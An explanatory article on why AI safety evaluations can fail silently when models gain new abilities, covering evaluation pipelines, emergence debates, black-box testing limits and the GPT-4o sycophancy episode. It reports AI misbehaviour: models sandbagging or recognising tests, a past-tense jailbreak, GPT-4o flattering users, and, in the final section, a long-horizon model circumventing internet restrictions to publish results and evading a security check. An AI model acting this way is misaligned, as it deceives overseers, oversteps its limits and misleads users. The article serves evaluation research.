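# Silent failure of AI safety evaluations when a model changes in kind

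## What is a silent failure of a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation is one or more tests that help people decide whether an AI model is safe enough to use. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out work on a computer. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a model will do by examining its inner workings, so developers and outside testers, such as government institutes, give the models tasks, attack them and grade the results. Decisions about whether to release a model depend partly on those grades.

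A safety evaluation fails silently when it keeps producing normal-looking results that no longer answer the question it was designed to answer. The score is in the usual range and the write-up looks the same as before, but the model may be unsafe. The risk is greatest when a new model has an ability that earlier models lacked, because the evaluation's designers had only the earlier models to learn from.

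### The parts of an evaluation pipeline

The evaluation pipeline is the series of steps between a feared harm and a decision about a model. For example, the feared harm might be that someone with little skill could point an AI model at a company's computer network and have the model take it over unaided.

Testers first need tasks that stand in for that harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Choosing this task means judging that success in the simulation goes with the ability to attack real networks. Evaluators call the property they want to measure the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from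 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to define the construct precisely and in advance, and to justify each choice of task.

Elicitation comes next. It covers the prompts, tools, training and computing time that testers use to get a model to perform at its best. They usually count computing time in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and an attacker with more patience than the testers may get it to do more.

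The environment is the setting in which the model works. AISI's networks are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether a run counts as a success, a failure or a harm. "The Last Ones" is simple to score, by counting the steps completed. Free-text answers are harder to score, and another language model often grades them. The network's guide recommends checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

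In AISI's first round of results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A developer needs a threshold to turn a score of this kind into a decision. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards before general release for any model that finishes the attack at least once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would meet that threshold and Opus 4.6 would not. Developers publish rules of roughly this form in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades one framework that relies on "early warning evaluations", which should raise an alert while the model is still some way short of the dangerous level. The developer calls that distance a safety buffer, and says it may test more often or move the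 alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. The paper gives the framework half marks on elicitation because the developer had not shown that its efforts to draw out the model's capabilities would match those of a real attacker.

Official guidance covers this last step less fully than the earlier ones. The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes draft guidance on everything from choosing objectives and benchmarks to analysing and reporting the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, it is still largely up to developers to judge whether a given result makes a release acceptable, and there is no established way to validate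 that judgement beforehand.

Safety evaluations also use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, to find weaknesses before release. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that simple, well-formed tasks do not reveal how a model behaves under difficult or hostile conditions. If a developer has trained its model to refuse network attacks, a red team might present the attack as a classroom exercise or split it into steps that each look harmless. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. Its results also depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what access they have, so finding nothing does not establish that the risk is low.

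Stress-testing means running a model in difficult or extreme situations to see whether its behaviour or its safeguards hold. The pipeline in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) has a stress-testing stage that first gives the model each harmful request as published. It then varies the wording, register or framing, or asks the model to reconsider. Finally, it places the request inside a simulated job with documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish the task. The second step assumes that the rewordings leave the harm unchanged. People rated the rewordings blind to check this, but most assumptions in a pipeline are harder to check.

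### Silent and visible failure

A failure is visible when the pipeline stops being informative and the problem is obvious, because the software crashes, every model scores at the ceiling, or the error range becomes too wide to use.

AISI ran into this kind of failure when measuring "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's set of narrower cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. Because the models failed so rarely, the upper error bars became very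 large, and without the token limit AISI could not calculate a horizon. A reader of the chart can see that the task set can no longer measure these models' horizons well. AISI says so itself and is building harder tests.

A silent failure gives no visible sign that it has happened. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a closely related idea. Let M be a measurement, and let D be the distribution of values that M returns when a system is working properly. M is blind to a type of failure if, while the system is failing in that way, the value of M still looks like a draw from D and no other measurement in use reveals the failure. The paper calls this blindness incidental if some available measurement would have revealed the failure but nobody had deployed it. It calls the blindness structural if no function of the available signals could have revealed the failure, so that testers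 need a new source of evidence.

One of Bajaj's examples is Horizon, the accounting system of the UK Post Office. It produced false discrepancies, the auditors treated its output as the truth, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, but the case shows how long a broken check can appear to work. Bajaj also classes 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. That figure is weak evidence of how often safety evaluations fail silently, since most of the incidents concern products in use, and the collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

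Bajaj's definition applies only while the system is failing, but a safety evaluation can also fail silently on a harmless model. The developer's decision to release that model is then right by luck.

### When a model changes in kind

Lun Wang argues in "Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming" (17 May 2026) that current tests share the weakness of assuming that the next model will be a stronger version of the present one. The safety buffer described above, for example, is a distance along a scale. It protects against a model that moves along the scale faster than expected, but not against a danger that the scale does not measure.

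Wang's example is a model that steers people by leaving out true facts. Suppose a user asks such a model to compare two pension plans. The model describes both plans' returns correctly but omits the exit fee on the plan it is steering the user towards. A grader that checks each statement against a reference finds no error, so the model gets full marks for factual accuracy. A developer who treats factual accuracy as honesty then concludes that the model is honest.

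That conclusion requires the further assumption that a model misleads people only by telling them false things. This is reasonable for a model whose main fault is getting facts wrong. It fails for a model that can work out what a listener will infer from an incomplete account, because that model can mislead without saying anything false. The score may not reveal the problem, since a model that skilful probably also knows more facts, so its accuracy may rise.

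For testing purposes, a change in kind is a change in a model that makes false an assumption needed to draw a conclusion about safety from a test score. Researchers dispute whether "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow, are real jumps, but the definition does not require a jump because gradual improvement can also make an assumption false.

Whether a model has changed in kind therefore depends on the pipeline that tests it. AISI found an example in its work on token budgets with the security firm Irregular. Until late 2025, giving a model a larger budget in cybersecurity tests rarely changed the result, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. From November 2025 this began to change. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field, and with them solved tasks that no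 model had solved before. These were simply better models for a pipeline with a generous limit, but they had changed in kind for one that used a tight limit to conclude "this model cannot do the task", and the capped score did not show the change. The blindness was incidental in Bajaj's sense, since raising the limit was enough to expose it.

Some pipelines assume something much closer to their own conclusion. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, which used test results to argue that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, or covertly work against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument assumes the model lacks these abilities, which is what it should demonstrate. The paper argues that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have both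 the means and a reason to underperform on tests for that awareness, and concludes that such evaluations have a "finite shelf life". The objection is not evidence that the model schemed, but it identifies tests that would give the same reassuring result whether a model lacked the abilities or was hiding them, the distinction they most need to make.

### What a pass is worth

The effect of a silent failure can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given the evidence. Suppose 10% of 1,000 new models are dangerous. The pipeline wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe models, so 855 of them pass. The number of dangerous models that also pass depends on the detection rate, which is the share of dangerous models that the pipeline flags.

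| | Detection rate 90% | Detection rate 20% | Detection rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 80 | 95 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a passing model is dangerous | 1.2% | 8.6% | 10% |

If p is the share of models that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous models that the evaluation detects, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, then a model that passes is dangerous with probability p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

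With a detection rate of 90%, a pass cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%. If a new ability has lowered the detection rate to 20% without anyone noticing, the chance after a pass is 8.6%, about seven times as high, but the report is the same. If the detection rate falls to 5%, the pipeline flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so a pass provides no information. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true share of dangerous models, but the comparison between the columns does not require a precise figure for that share.

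The score does not show the detection rate. Measuring that rate directly takes models known to be dangerous in the relevant way, and for a new ability there may be none. A long list of tests may give less assurance than its length suggests, because the tests can overlap. The DeepMind safety case relied on eleven tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* judges that they amount to about three distinct ones. Suppose each distinct test catches 30% of dangerous models, independently of the others. Eleven distinct tests would together catch 98%, and three would catch 66%. With the other figures as before, a model that passed would have a 0.2% chance of being dangerous with eleven distinct tests and a 3.9% chance with three.

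### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. The report attributes this gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Second, benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Third, no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training merely by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The report adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

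Not every gap between benchmark scores and performance in practice is a silent failure. In everyday work, models usually do better on benchmarks than in practice, and testers who know the size of a steady gap can allow for it. It is harder to allow for a gap that widens while the scores stay the same. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave language models further training intended only to make their tone warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

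## Do AI models change in kind, or only in degree?

A change in kind can be gradual, but a sudden one gives testers less warning. When abilities build up steadily, testers can anticipate them and write harder tests. An evaluation pipeline that suited one model may be useless for the next if new abilities appear without notice. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities gradually or suddenly.

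### The evidence for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper measures size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scores on an emergent ability stay near chance as compute grows, then rise well above chance once compute passes some threshold.

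One of their charts shows how well models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

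The Word in Context benchmark has a more worrying history for testers. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, without the change of architecture they had proposed. GPT-3's developers had a reasonable explanation for the failure, but more scale turned out to be enough.

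Grokking is a sudden change within the training of a single network. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on half of the equations in a table of division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its answers to the other half showed very little sign that it had learned the rule until about 100,000 steps, and were almost perfect only after close to a million. Someone who tested it at 50,000 steps would have correctly concluded that it had only memorised its examples, but more training on the same examples made that conclusion false.

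The delay was also sensitive to small changes in the amount of training data. On a related task, when the training set held 25–30% of all the equations, removing another 1% lengthened the median delay by 40–50%.

Grokking looks less abrupt from inside the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe later work that identified the mechanism a network uses for modular addition. The mechanism grew gradually during the long stretch when test accuracy was flat. They also warn against applying the numbers to language models, whose training differs in the amount of data and in how often each example is repeated.

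### The scoring objection

The best-known reply to Wei and colleagues is that many of the jumps come from how answers are scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) start from a model whose chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size. If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, and each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p to the power L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

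For a ten-token answer, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter between the first row and the last, while the share of fully correct answers rises more than eightfold. The count of wrong tokens falls steadily. Small test sets make the improvement look more sudden than it is. A model that gets half its tokens right will answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a 100-question test it will probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

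Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct each one, instead of all-or-nothing. When they kept the all-or-nothing score and added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases. Over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the model rates the correct option as the most likely, and the other only when the output matches the target exactly. The researchers also produced a jump deliberately. Small networks trained to compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when the score counted only reconstructions whose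 error fell below a chosen cutoff.

In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer says the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Schaeffer's paper is more careful, stating that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages and not ruling out real ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled emergence.

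The objection also leaves safety testers with a practical problem, because many harms are all-or-nothing. A program meant to exploit a security flaw is of little use to a criminal if it is only 90% correct. Scoring with partial credit may show a smoother trend, but testers still need to know when whole attempts will start to succeed.

A better metric does not always make downstream performance easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of science questions, they first measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer among everything it could write next. This probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they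 compared the correct answer only with the other options offered. A larger model may assign more probability to both the right answer and a particular wrong one, so its choice depends on which probability grows faster. The Brier score, a continuous measure that made jumps in performance disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost predictability.

### Are the jumps a matter of chance?

Researchers usually plot one training run for each model size, but a run's result depends partly on its random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from 200 seeds at each size and tested them on longer problems than they had seen. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. The share of successful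 runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at the size where the successful cluster became the larger one.

The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain them. They also appeared when the researchers reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, a real language model, and retrained it from 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the 500-million-parameter version split into runs that could not produce a valid answer and runs that scored at chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reliably scored at chance or better.

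These results count against both of the earlier positions. A single model may really have an ability that a slightly smaller one lacks, but the size at which this happens depends partly on chance.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behaviour in ordinary language-model training and identified a mechanism for it. They used the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the small models never learned it, but all ten models at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and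 the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. The researchers inserted the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, and this recovered most of the missing performance. This is better evidence of a real change than a steep benchmark curve, because it identifies what changed inside the model and shows that the change produced the ability.

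Overall training progress can look smooth even if abrupt changes are common, because many changes at different times add up to a smooth curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated a model's average error into errors on individual examples and along different directions of learning. They could then identify when an arithmetic model learned to carry a digit, which the curves for individual examples did not reveal. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment.

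Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several definitions, including an ability that appears suddenly and one for which nobody explicitly trained the model. An ability can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if there is a mechanism behind it. The claim that GPT-3's arithmetic is emergent does not hold when the metric changes. The Pythia result does better because it rests on a continuous probability and a tested mechanism.

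As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues consider the question partly settled. The choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internals. However, according to the survey, a sharp overall change can come from many components that each change gradually. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

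The evidence for random jumps comes almost entirely from models far smaller than the ones safety evaluators test. Training hundreds of copies of a leading model would cost too much, so nobody knows how much its abilities depend on the random seed. Some real jumps seem likely in the largest models, but how often they happen is unknown.

### How smooth growth can break a test

Lun Wang holds that evaluations can fail silently whether models change in jumps or improve smoothly. This is easy to accept if the jumps are real, but it needs more argument if progress is smooth. The best reason to accept it in that case is that an assumption an evaluation relies on can be true on one part of a smooth curve and false on the next.

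Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, is a simple example. In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei explains that he stopped using it when GPT-4's answers were more likely to be marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key than because of a mistake by the model. Suppose that 5% of the key is wrong (an invented figure), that errors in the key and the model are independent, and that the few questions on which both are wrong can be ignored.

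| Model's true error rate | Score on the test | Share of marked errors that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 17% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 93.2% | 72% |

The model and its score improve steadily, but the score doesn't show that, somewhere around the second row, most of the "errors" stop being real errors. A tester who studied them to find the model's weaknesses would by then be studying mainly flaws in the answer key. Wei noticed this because he knew what was in the errors.

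Models' ability to recognise tests could cause the same problem in a safety evaluation. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously remarked that it might be in a test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and recognises 2% of them as tests. Even if it would otherwise have misbehaved in every run it recognised, its true rate of misbehaviour is at most 3%. If recognition rises to 40%, even gradually, the same test result is compatible with a true rate of up to 41%.

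### Three recent shifts

Several of the largest recent changes in how models work could have broken tests in this way.

The first is step-by-step reasoning. A test that asks for an immediate answer assumes that this answer is close to the model's best. That was reasonable for smaller models in 2022, since Wei and colleagues report that writing out intermediate steps beat answering directly only once training compute reached around 10²³ operations. Above that scale, the same test underestimated the model. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which widens the gap between their immediate answers and their best ones.

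Better training methods can also give smaller models an ability that only larger ones had before. In one early experiment, extra training on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Later, people rated a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, above much larger ones. A rule that exempted small models from testing because they could not follow instructions would have become outdated even if models had not grown larger.

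Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of job a model can complete on its own. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it finishes a ten-step test 90% of the time and has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it finishes the same test 99% of the time and has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Its test score rises by nine points, while the length of job it can complete grows tenfold. This arithmetic is rough, because real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but it suggests why results on short tasks may not predict how a model handles a week of unsupervised work. AISI recorded a case of the same problem when it found that recent models could make use of higher token limits.

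A third shift is the use of many agents, copies of a model that work on a task together. An evaluation pipeline that runs one agent at a time is adequate only if the danger lies in what one agent can do. If a single agent finds a way into a network in 1% of attempts, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Copies of the same model tend to fail in similar ways, which lowers that figure, while agents that share what they have learned may raise it. The single-agent score is 1% in either case. Gradual improvement in the model's skill at dividing up work is enough to cause this shift, once a team becomes worth its cost.

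### What steady trends offer testers

The gradualists are right that smooth progress gives testers an advantage. Wei and colleagues note that the prediction error of language models has followed regular curves as compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude. If a related measure of a dangerous ability also changes steadily, testers can prepare harder tasks before the old ones become too easy. Time horizons are one attempt at such a measure.

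Giving partial credit can provide the warning. If AISI had counted only full takeovers in its simulated network attack, the score would have hidden most of Claude Opus 4.6's progress. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with extra arithmetic questions also supports this practice, because the small GPT-3 models had some ability but the usual test was too coarse to detect it.

But extending a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Testers could add harder factual questions every year and still miss the misleading omissions in Wang's example.

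The trend may also be uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to recognise tests grows predictably with size across 15 models from four families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) measured more sizes within two families and found no predictable growth. Recognition rose and fell irregularly in Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 2 the signal weakened as the models grew, so a tester who extrapolated from the first result would have predicted the wrong direction.

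Wang's claim therefore holds, but the risk of silent failure differs between the two views. If abilities grow smoothly, testers can sometimes measure an assumption behind a test and predict when it will fail. For example, anyone who had checked the answer key of Natural Questions and found 5% of it wrong could have predicted roughly when the test would stop being useful for finding a model's errors. If abilities arrive partly by chance, there may be no trend from which to make such a prediction. Testers then have to repeat the test on every newly trained model. They should also be cautious about treating a smaller model's failure on the test as reassuring, since another model trained at the same size might have passed.

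## Which assumptions can a new capability break unnoticed?

Passing a safety test shows only that a model behaved well on the cases in the test. To conclude anything about other cases, testers need an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. Suppose two models are identical except that the second complies with harmful requests that arrive in the middle of a long computer log. A test of 1,000 harmful requests includes none in that form, and both models refuse them all. A perfect score therefore doesn't prove that the first model is safe, because the second model got one too.

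Testers usually have some reason to dismiss the second model, such as never having seen one like it. But that reason is based on earlier models, and a new capability can make it outdated without changing any test answers.

### The limits of black-box testing

In black-box testing, testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong such testing can be. The proofs concern a model that behaves unsafely when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and otherwise answers exactly as a safe model would. The trigger appears with probability ε in the test inputs and with a higher probability δ in real use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow but driven only in a snowy region.

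If a fraction ε of test inputs contain the trigger, testers who draw m inputs at random miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. When one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a 10,000-input test misses it 90% of the time, and testers would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of meeting it once. Srivastava proves that, however testers analyse the results, their worst-case average error in estimating the rate of harm in use is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the fraction of real-world inputs that contain the trigger and L is the difference in the rate of harm between inputs with and without it. If the trigger appears in 10% of real use and always causes harm, and harm never occurs without it, this error is at least about 2.3 percentage points for the 10,000-input test.

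Red teams do better because they choose each attempt based on the last. Srivastava's bound for testers who adapt is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is tiny when ε is small. To construct a trigger that is common in use but that adaptive testers cannot find, the proof has to assume something like a secret key that is available in deployment and that testers cannot feasibly guess. All these results describe the worst case. They show that good test results cannot rule out such a trigger by themselves, but they are not evidence that any real model has one.

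Access to a model's internals can help testers estimate the rate of harm. Suppose they have a sample of inputs from real use and a probe, a tool that reads from the model's internal activity whether the trigger is active. Srivastava shows that 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η) samples are then enough to estimate the rate to within r, with at most an η probability of failure. The quality of the probe, γ, is its accuracy on inputs with the trigger plus its accuracy on inputs without it, minus 1. If both accuracies are 90%, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If both are 60%, the formula gives about a million. A new capability may leave testers without a working probe, since they would not yet know what to look for.

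Black-box testing is also harder if the test items were in the model's training data. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves that outputs on such items support an accurate evaluation essentially only when a small set of inputs accounts for most real use. This is true of some products, such as text-to-speech systems. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, the 1,000 most common words made up nearly three quarters of the total, and the top 10,000 nearly 93%. A system that handled those words well would be useful even if it had memorised them. Requests that could lead to serious harm are rare and varied, so safety testers can seldom rely on a small set of inputs. Talwar also shows that, for some tasks, testers can do better by giving the model new inputs.

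Memorising test items makes a model look more dangerous on a test of hazardous knowledge, but safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

### Six assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers who use tests as evidence of safety should state and defend the assumptions behind those tests. The paper's list includes the first three assumptions in this table.

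| Assumption | How a new capability makes it false | What the results show | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests include the relevant behaviour | The model begins to do something that no test tracks | Good scores on everything tested | Looks too safe |
| Testers brought out the model's real ability | The model can use tools, time or methods that testers did not provide | A low capability score | Looks too safe |
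| Failing an easier proxy task rules out the dangerous one | The model finds a route that bypasses the proxy | Failure on the proxy | Looks too safe |
| The unit tested is the unit that does harm | The model works for days, or in a group | Acceptable single answers or actions | Looks too safe |
| The tested model is the one in use | The model goes on learning from its users | The original results, unchanged | Either way |
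| The grader can judge the output | The model's output is beyond the grader's understanding | A plausible rate of harm | Either way |

Most of the errors make a model look safer than it is, because a test gives the same result when it misses a danger as when there is none.

### Coverage and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

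*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

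OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well in it.

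Whether this update to GPT-4o was a change in kind depends on which inference one examines. The model could already flatter people, so it needed no new ability. But OpenAI had treated users' approval as a sign that the model was good for them, and the update made that assumption much less reliable. For the user trial, then, the model had changed in kind in the sense used here. The problem with the standard tests was simpler: none of them covered a known risk. Expert testers had noticed something that the scores did not show, so the failure was not completely silent.

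OpenAI says its users had changed too, asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous. Its tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify assuming full coverage of that kind of harm if they can find every route a malicious person would find. They consider full coverage much harder to justify for AI systems that act on their own, which may notice routes people do not. The GPT-4o case fits neither category, since the harm came from ordinary conversations.

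### Elicitation and proxy tasks

A low score is evidence of inability only if testers made a good enough attempt to get the model to succeed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot do serious harm in cyberspace, says that limited elicitation may be enough if the concern is unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers call for a more thorough process, up to the best methods known. But those methods come from work on earlier models. For example, the token limits that were usual until late 2025 made the next models look weaker than they were.

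Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can give themselves an advantage over malicious users. Testers can take a version of the model that has had no safety training and train it further on the task, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If the testers still fail, it is reasonable to expect that most attackers will too. There is no such comparison for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, so testers need to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for testers to show that they have done this. The model may also underperform deliberately.

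Testers cannot ask a model to attack a real power station, so they give it an easier proxy task and treat failure as reassuring. This works only if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. For instance, a model that fails to find and exploit a flaw in a program could still get into a company's network if it can persuade an employee to reveal a password. Testers who concluded from its failure that the network was safe would be wrong, even though the test result was accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think experts may know the methods of human attackers well enough to choose valid proxies for misuse. They are much more doubtful about autonomous systems, which might succeed in ways that no person would.

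Risk also depends on the user's technical skill. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that a skilled user could build an agent around a model, and that this agent might be more capable than the same person asking the model for help. Testing one of these setups therefore does not establish the risk from the other.

Proxies can also exaggerate danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they do not establish whether anyone could act on it. Reports on these exercises rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could achieve using an ordinary web search. If that person could achieve about as much by searching, the model has added little risk.

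### Long tasks and groups of agents

Many tests grade one answer or one action at a time. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) uses the term "scope invalidity" for the mismatch between such tests and systems that carry out long tasks.

Long tasks raise the risk in two ways. First, rare errors accumulate. If each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, a test of 20 actions will show harm about 0.2% of the time, while a job of 5,000 actions will cause it 39% of the time. Testers can estimate this risk if they know the rate for single actions. Second, a series of actions can do harm together even if each is acceptable alone. The rate for single actions may then be zero, so testers cannot use it to estimate the risk of the whole task.

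OpenAI had such a case in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case the model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed a benchmark's instructions instead and published them on a public website, after spending about an hour finding a way around its internet restrictions. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused access to the model.

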